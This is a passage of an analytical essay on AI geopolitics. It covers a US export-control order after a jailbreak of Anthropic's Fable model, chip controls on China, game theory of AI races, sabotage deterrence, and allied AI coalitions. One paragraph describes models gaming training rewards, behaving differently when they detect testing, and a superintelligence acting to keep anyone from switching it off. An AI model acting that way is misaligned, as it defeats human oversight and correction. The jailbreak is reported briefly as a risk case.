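The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the test with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls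 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that more than 100 security researchers publicly objected to the ban.

Officials judged the risk by what the model could do without its safeguards. One told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, and that the government first had to protect its own systems against models of that level. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had been overconfident. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little. Someone might still have found a broader one soon, though, and Anthropic itself says that perfect protection is probably impossible.

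On 26 June the government let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to DW, the company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

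### Nationality, allies and one government's power

Citizenship is a poor basis for controlling access to an online service. An account usually comes with an email address, a means of payment and an approximate location, none of which proves nationality. Business customers are harder to check because their software sends requests for employees whom the developer never sees. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House official, expected users to have to prove their citizenship. A company could check passports, given time, but the check would still admit an American who works for a Chinese laboratory and exclude a British engineer who protects a hospital's computers.

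The chip rules instead depend on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters. Owners can hide behind shell companies, but a chip seller can investigate one large customer more easily than an AI company can investigate the millions of users of a popular model. Anthropic was already blocking users from adversary countries when the order came, so the people who lost access were mostly Americans, people from allied countries and other foreigners whom nobody had accused of anything.

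Allies were not exempt. British users lost Fable along with everyone else, even though the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had helped to test its safeguards before release. American organisations were the first to regain Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign Glasswing partners with the government. Other Claude models stayed available throughout, so no ally lost access to AI altogether. But a foreign bank or ministry that had moved its work to Fable in that first week learned that another country's government could stop that work within an evening. Abecassis and colleagues warned mid-sized powers about this dependency.

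One department ended worldwide use of a commercial product within five hours, without a public hearing or published evidence. The threat of another order gives the government influence over models that it has not restricted. A person familiar with the case described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Soon afterwards, following talks with the government, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to The Indian Express (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked the idea of the government picking customers.

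There is a good case for letting a government stop a dangerous release quickly, and Anthropic accepts it. The company wants a law with a transparent process and technical standards that apply to every developer. Such a law would protect American companies from arbitrary orders, but would not by itself give foreign users any say. The episode therefore supports premise 5, that control by one state can create the kind of unchecked power it is meant to prevent. That power is also limited, because Washington could switch off Fable in every country but not Kimi K2.7, whose weights people had already downloaded.

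### Have the chip controls worked?

China builds power stations quickly but is short of chips. Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the compute of 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts. That is about 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, attribute Huawei's weaker and less efficient chips to American export controls. Epoch AI's figures are approximate because it inferred them partly from satellite pictures of cooling equipment. A single site also cannot show what China would have built without the controls.

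Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's, or less than 4 per cent. About 430,000 of the Huawei chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the company stockpiled before export controls or smuggled in afterwards. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

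The main argument against the controls is that they have sped up the growth of China's own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes how Huawei, cut off from the best factories, has learned to link many weaker chips into large systems, while customers in China are increasingly ordered to buy Chinese products. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. If China's industry catches up, the United States will have lost both chip sales to China and the ability to cut off its supply.

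The controls on chips have probably increased China's effort to make its own, since companies that cannot buy from Nvidia turn to Huawei. But the controls on manufacturing equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, now produces HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, though only a fifth of its output is usable. So far, the extra effort has not made up for the lack of equipment.

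Selling China more chips might not slow its chip industry down either. Beijing discouraged imports of both the H20 and the H200 when Washington allowed them, so cheap Nvidia chips may not keep Chinese companies dependent, as hoped. If Beijing changed its mind, the sales would immediately add a large amount of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029.

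### Delay and denial

A control denies a capability if the target never gets it, and delays it if the target gets it later. A simple calculation shows why a shortage of compute may only cause delay. Suppose that the compute behind the best models grows by a factor *g* each year, and that a rival using the same methods always has 1/*r* as much. The rival then reaches each level after

lag = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g) months.

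According to Epoch AI's customs data, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If compute grows fourfold a year, which is an assumption, China's lag would be 17 months, more than twice as long as most benchmark estimates. Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways, perhaps by learning from published research, copying outputs, devising more efficient methods, or devoting more of their chips to training. By the same formula, China would fall about five months further behind if it lost all its rented and smuggled compute, some 44 per cent of its supply.

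Early reactions to the November rule suggest some delay. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its models more slowly and update them later. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have fewer in reserve. They also publish many of China's strongest open-weight models, so the rule could delay those too. The rule is too recent for any effect to appear in test results.

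The value of a delay depends on what others do in that time. Six months helps Glasswing partners who are repairing software if they finish the repairs before it ends. If AI research becomes automated, a few months could matter far more than they do now, and a shortage of chips would hold back even a rival with stolen weights. Chip controls would then come closest to denying a rival the capability instead of delaying it, but only while the rival's chip factories remain behind.

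A delay does much less to limit repression at home, because controls on future chips or secret models will not remove systems already in use. Chinese courts and prisons use language models well below the frontier, and the facial recognition that helped police contain protests is even older.

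## Racing, deterrence or agreement: what rival states gain from each

Chip controls can delay a rival, but a government must still decide how to use that time. It can race to build superintelligence first, threaten to sabotage any rival that gets close, or agree with its rivals that nobody will build it yet. Governments can only guess how likely a race is to end in disaster and how badly a victorious rival would behave, and the best choice depends largely on both.

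### A worked example

A simple game-theory model, with invented numbers, illustrates the choice rival states face. Two equally capable states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth −100, and a disaster, such as humans losing control of the AI, is worth −200 to both states. If both hold back, each gets 40 from slower, safer progress. If only one races, it wins unless there is a disaster. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning.

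Suppose that the risk of disaster is 10 per cent if one state races and 30 per cent if both do, since competitors cut corners. A lone racer can then expect

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70,

while a state that holds back as its rival races can expect

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−200) = −110.

If both race, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out, leaving only the expected loss from disaster, 0.3 × (−200) = −60. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with risks of 30 and 40 per cent.

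| What the two states do | Result for one state, risks of 10% and 30% | Result for one state, risks of 30% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 40 | 40 |
| It races alone | 70 | 10 |
| Only its rival races | −110 | −130 |
| Both race | −60 | −80 |

With the lower risks, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 40 if the rival holds back, and −60 instead of −110 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get −60, although both would have got 40 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help on its own, because each state would gain by breaking it.

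With the higher risks, a state that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back, because its payoff is 40 rather than 10. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because its payoff is −80 rather than −130. This is an assurance game, or trust dilemma. Neither state wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word, but each needs to find out whether the other is keeping it. The game changes when a lone race carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, because racing alone then has the same expected payoff as mutual restraint (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−200) = 40).

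Trust does not have to be complete. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is the better choice when

40p − 130(1 − p) > 10p − 80(1 − p),

which requires *p* to be above 62.5 per cent. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game and that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect. In their own example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being the only one to hold back 0. With those numbers, restraint pays as soon as *p* exceeds one in nine. The requirement is so low because they make a mutual race almost as bad as defeat. A government that dreads defeat much more than a race will want far better evidence.

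The two states may also disagree about the risk. If one believes the lower figures, it will race whatever the other does, and the other's best reply is to race too, even if it believes the higher figures. Convincing only one government of the danger is therefore not enough to prevent a race. Experts give no clear guidance on whether the risk is above or below 20 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale.

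### Head starts, enmity and what the models leave out

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite that survey and build a fuller model, in which one state can have a head start. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, it causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time. A state whose rival is holding back does best to hold back too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1.

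Here *C* is the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster, set at 85 per cent. *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology, and *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both take equal care. For equal rivals with everything at stake (*W* = 1) and little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula gives 8.9 as the value of *C* above which a state should hold back even if its rival races. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the two states are in an assurance game.

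A clear lead changes the result. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning and a disaster is twice as bad as a win is good, the leader should hold back regardless of what its rival does. The rival should race, because recklessness is its best hope of catching up, so a cautious leader cannot count on others to hold back too.

"Pausing" in this model means developing slowly and with full precautions, and a state that pauses can still win. The results therefore support slowing development more than stopping it completely. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

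*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) explains why hostility makes a race more dangerous. In its model, each team chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, and *s* is also the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

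Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and everyone knows it. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its precautions to just below *s* − Δ. It will do so if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its own precautions down to

s = Δ/e,

or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of a safe outcome is only 20 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, it rises to 50 per cent.

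Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger. So can information about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. Some openness between states could avoid this problem, since inspectors could in principle confirm that nobody is racing without revealing any state's capabilities.

All these models treat a state as a single player that chooses once. Real governments can change course, spend more on safety without stopping development, or face a third state that joins the race later. They also have to deal with their own companies. An American laboratory may worry more about a domestic competitor than about China, so an agreement with China would not slow it down unless the US government enforced it at home.

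### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and fears an authoritarian state would use it to make its rule permanent. China has the means to compete, so he wants the United States to build it first. He argues that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). The leader could spend part of its lead on making the AI safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dario Amodei has likewise called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman).

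In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose this view but give two more arguments for it. Researchers may need to study advanced systems and use them as assistants to learn how to control them, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Delay would also postpone the cures and economic growth that safe AI could bring.

Game theory gives some support to the case for racing. In both versions of the worked example, a state that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Armstrong's model also supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lead is valuable, because the leader in the model takes precautions in proportion to its lead. But a lead over China helps only if the leading company is also ahead of its American competitors, or if the government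 makes them all slow down together. The government must also want to use the lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions and argue that they make a race self-defeating. If superintelligence really gives its owner a decisive advantage, an American project threatens the survival of China and Russia, which then have a reason to attack it. They see only three ways to avoid this risk:

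- The rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely because it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- The rivals think they can still win. The race is then so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Stealing the project's research would help rivals keep up, but preventing the theft would give them more reason to use force. If the project succeeds, the few people who control it gain the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners.

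Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race: a rival may overtake the state that started it, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two. The third arises because developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Frontier systems can also often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.

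A race increases this danger by leaving less time for safety research and drawing money and staff away from it. It also encourages secrecy, so rivals are less likely to share what they learn about control. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, and control methods are most likely to fail when the system outgrows them within weeks. Their argument doesn't require any particular estimate of the risk, only that an AI strong enough to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's.

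Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out their case as a table of payoffs. In the version they attribute to advocates of racing, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. They lower the 4 to 3 because they doubt that winning would bring dominance, and the 2 to 1 because they think a mutual race is more dangerous than advocates admit. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a government worried about its rival would race anyway. Their conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that a state can make its rival less likely to race by not racing itself. They point out that talent still moves between leading countries and that many companies publish their model weights, which would be odd if governments were already racing seriously.

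### Why a bargain may fail before it starts

War destroys wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to bluff, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain. The second reason, called the commitment problem, is most severe when one side is about to grow much stronger.

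Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both prefer any split that gives them at least 40. Now suppose that one state will soon have an AI that raises its chance of victory to 95 per cent. Fighting will then be worth 85 to it, so any settlement it accepts will leave its rival at most 15. The stronger state could promise today to keep to an even split, but once it had the AI, it would gain by demanding more. The rival can still get 40 by fighting now, so it may attack first. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers this commitment problem the more important of Fearon's two reasons in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

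Doubt about whether the AI will succeed makes attacking less attractive to the rival, and so do nuclear weapons. Suppose the rival expects an even split to last if the AI fails. It then does better to wait unless it thinks the AI has more than a 29 per cent chance of success. Rendall and colleagues think many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. If war reduced the rival's payoff by 60 instead of 10, as a nuclear exchange easily might, attacking would be worth −10, and even the worst settlement would be better.

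History offers examples of both restraint and risk-taking when a rival is gaining power. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In the Cuban missile crisis, however, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a shift in the balance of power. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. They suggest that a state might risk a limited attack, with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, if it expected the war to stay limited. A deliberate nuclear strike to disable a data centre seems much less likely than deniable sabotage.

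### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. Each great power would know that its rivals would disable any AI project aimed at dominance, so none would start one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it is already the default, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.

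The threatened attacks would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the victim might mistake the damage for bad luck. Next would come open cyber-attacks on data centres or their power supply, then missile strikes on the same targets, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but not from spies or hackers. Construction would also take three to five times as long, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

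Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a standoff based on deterrence to both main alternatives. They expect an American crash programme to provoke an attack, even though its purpose is to make such an attack irrelevant. They expect a voluntary moratorium to collapse because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. To keep the standoff stable, they propose that states tell one another how they would respond to particular acts, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

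In the lower-risk version of the worked example, if sabotage leaves a lone racer with 0, racing has a lower expected value than mutual restraint only when sabotage succeeds more than 43 per cent of the time. A rival with a 70 per cent chance of discovering the project in time and a 60 per cent chance of then disabling it would succeed 42 per cent of the time, just short of what is needed to make restraint the better choice.

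Detection is the weaker half of that calculation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for AI dominance may look like an ordinary company improving its product. If AI automates research, the decisive progress could happen inside an existing data centre, with nothing new for satellites to detect. A state might miss such a project, or attack a harmless one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that fires missiles at a site because it wrongly believes its opponent is training a powerful system there.

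They also warn that the lower steps of the ladder might stop working. If developers used their own AI to find and repair security flaws, missiles might be the only credible threat left. Even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyber-attacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. As algorithms and chips improve, a dangerous project will need fewer chips and could eventually spread across many small sites. Deterrence also works only if each side knows that the other takes the danger seriously enough to attack, and a government that regards superintelligence as fantasy will not believe the threat.

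These objections do not show that deterrence is worse than an open race, which could also lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell which is riskier. Sabotage could plausibly give states more time in an emergency, but it is a poor long-term substitute for an agreement, especially since the inspections that would make it safer depend on having one.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

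A state that is ahead could instead try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear from its lead. In the higher-risk version of the worked example, suppose that the harm from losing were 20 instead of 100, because each state expected a victorious rival to leave it alone. The confidence needed for restraint would fall from 62.5 to 37.5 per cent. Reassurance would not end the prisoner's dilemma in the lower-risk version, where each state has an incentive to race for the prize itself.

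Patell and Guest examine how the United States could commit itself not to threaten other states' survival. They see two obstacles. Its intentions may change, and a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger.

Making a large sacrifice to show peaceful intent does not solve either problem. A government that secretly planned to dominate others would gain more from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one would, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice to look harmless. A commitment has to carry a penalty for later aggression, and in Patell and Guest's simplest model that penalty must be at least as large as everything an aggressive government could gain by breaking its promise. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary,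 and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

One proposal is to place many of the leader's AI chips in a country it does not control. American companies could still use them over the internet, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. A strong enough aggressor might capture the chips first, though it would have to strike the host and its other target at the same time. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that physically cannot fire unless an enemy has attacked. Both sides would have an incentive to fool the sensors that detect an attack, and rivals would need proof that no unrestricted weapons existed elsewhere.

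Less drastic steps are available now. Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, including a covert or fully automated one, and could receive fuller reports on secret weapons programmes. Patell and Guest doubt that these measures would satisfy a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. The measures could still sway a government that is unsure of both and only needs a reason not to risk attacking first.

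## Coordination among democracies and their partners

A state that leads in AI has trouble reassuring its rivals because it can break its promises whenever it likes. A group of states might be more believable, since each member would have reason to restrain the others. In several proposals based on this idea, states that already trust one another would pool either their controls on AI, by agreeing on who may buy chips and chipmaking machines, or their capability to build it, by training frontier systems together or at least owning them together. They would offer outsiders benefits in return for accepting limits.

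### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the best-known version of this idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted an "entente" of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, while sharing AI's benefits with a growing number of countries in exchange for their support. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his comparison of the plan to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology if they promised to use it peacefully. Amodei hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually find it better to "give up competing with democracies" than to face a stronger opponent.

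His later essays add conditions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors who might use AI to seize power. He wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda for every government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, he set out terms for members. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny both to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety tests, help defend one another, and align rules such as those for approving medicines. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the same standards.

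Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the chip ban that Amodei recommends. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined him in proposing a coalition to leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. Canada agreed, but the meeting produced no binding commitments.

### CoCom

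From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom's members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws but needed the consent of all the other members to make an exception for a listed item.

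The allies often disagreed about how strict to be. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions on China, and other members followed. In the 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, after misleading export officials about what it could do. CoCom closed soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's exports.

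A CoCom for AI would need fewer governments than the Cold War original, because few countries make the essential chips and chipmaking equipment. But their companies would lose more sales, since China is among the world's largest buyers of that equipment, while the Soviet bloc was a minor market for Western industry.

CoCom did not require its members to be democracies. Portugal belonged while it was a dictatorship, and Greece remained a member under the military junta of 1967 to 1974.

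### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The closest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*, seven countries signed its non-binding founding declaration on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

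Pax Silica grew quickly. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after its second summit in June 2026. At that summit, 35 governments also signed a declaration on AI policy, but it hardly resembles the common safety rules that Amodei wants. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

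On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sets out a shared understanding of which technologies and infrastructure need protection. VOA (2026) reports that the signatories will work together against theft and smuggling and plan working groups on subjects such as security and supply chains. But the declaration refers to enforcing "our respective policies", so each government still decides what to restrict. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, was not among the ten, but News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that it was expected to sign the following week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

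### Regime type or alignment with Washington

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are hereditary monarchies whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out, which makes them closed autocracies in V-Dem's terms. Both signed the San Francisco Declaration. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists Kazakhstan, another authoritarian state, as a member of Pax Silica. Canada, a liberal democracy, is not a member. The consortium's membership therefore does not follow regime type.

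Alignment with Washington explains the membership better, though not completely, since Canada is a military ally that shares intelligence with the United States. What a country can contribute probably matters too. The Gulf monarchies have money, cheap energy and room for data centres.

Whether undemocratic members are a problem for a coalition depends on its purpose. A friendly monarchy with no frontier developer is a small risk if the aim is to keep a rival great power from taking the lead. But if the aim is to stop governments from using AI to make themselves impossible to remove, the coalition also needs to protect the monarchy's own subjects, which a declaration about supply chains does not do. Amodei sees some danger in building large data centres in undemocratic countries, because their governments could seize them and run frontier models for their own purposes. He worries about this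 less than about China because these governments could use a model but could not develop a better one.

### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

Export controls do not stop companies inside a coalition from racing one another. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes that allied governments instead build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. He presents it as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

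Nine countries would found the project. Five of them already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join.

Under the draft treaty, members would stop training frontier models on their own. A member would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and would have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill hopes this would put the project far enough ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments.

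A country outside the project would be in "good standing" if it trained no frontier models without permission and did not attack members. It would then get cheap, restricted use of the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It could also trade in AI products. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

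### Who would decide

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, including which values to train into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone could block these, and so could any four of the nine founders.

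The table assumes that the eight smaller founders have equal shares and that countries hold all the remaining equity.

| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| The United States and five other founders | 61% | Passes | Fails, too few votes |
| The same six, plus other countries with 6% | 67% | Passes | Passes |
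| The United States, plus non-founders with 15% | 67% | Passes | Fails, only one founder |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The allies' protection depends on a single clause, the requirement for two-thirds of the founders, which the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out. Without it, the United States could overrule all eight of its partners with the help of non-founders that held 15 per cent. It might not need that help if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only shares that can vote, because the American share would then be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds.

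MacAskill also wants physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project once AGI exists. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to off-switches. Unlocking the encrypted weights would take six founders. Cryptographers have a standard way to divide a key like this. They hide the key *K* in a curve,

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

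choose the other coefficients at random, and give each founder one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal *K*, while five points fit every possible key equally well.

This protects a stored copy of the weights. But the founders must unlock the model to use it, and a government that controlled the data centre could then try to copy the weights from the chips' memory. MacAskill proposes the split only "if technically feasible".

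MacAskill thinks the United States might accept these limits because it would keep control of daily business while others helped to pay and guaranteed its supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or close their markets. He admits that such threats look far-fetched today. They would become plausible mainly if leaders believed that superintelligence was close.

### What the original Intelsat shows

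In the early 1960s the United States could have built a worldwide satellite system by itself. Instead it invited its allies to join, mainly to win influence in poorer countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that Congress passed the necessary law in 1962, the allies signed interim agreements in 1964, and the network covered the globe by 1969.

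Votes were based on expected telephone traffic. The United States held 60.1 per cent at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. For 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members, so at least some European countries had to agree. On matters such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so Europe could delay these decisions but not prevent them.

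The United States later gave up much of its power. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of votes at 40 per cent and ended an American company's management of the system. The Soviet Union's rival network stayed small.

A leading state can therefore agree to share control of an important technology when it sees political benefits. The terms also reflected the fact that the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink. The United States accepted less influence later in exchange for a quick agreement and more control at the start. A government that expects AI to widen its lead would have less reason to make that trade. Control of Intelsat also gave no country the means to overpower the others, and armed forces had their own satellites. The allies are in a stronger position now in one respect, because the United States cannot make leading AI chips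 without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, whereas it did not need its allies' technology to build satellites.

### A project without the United States or China

Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint project among "bridge powers", mid-sized countries that have researchers, data and computing centres but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. They would share a few large facilities and the costs of training, then license the resulting models to members.

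The case for the project is strongest on talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for American companies long ago, so the project would have to attract many of them back.

The shortage of compute is harder to fix. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, the five together would have less than half the compute of Colossus 2, a single site in Tennessee. Newer chips are several times as powerful, but American companies are installing those too. Future costs are also very uncertain. The blueprint's growth rate implies that the leading training run will cost about $38 billion in 2030, while MacAskill expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A group of rich countries could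 afford $38 billion but would struggle to pay $1 trillion.

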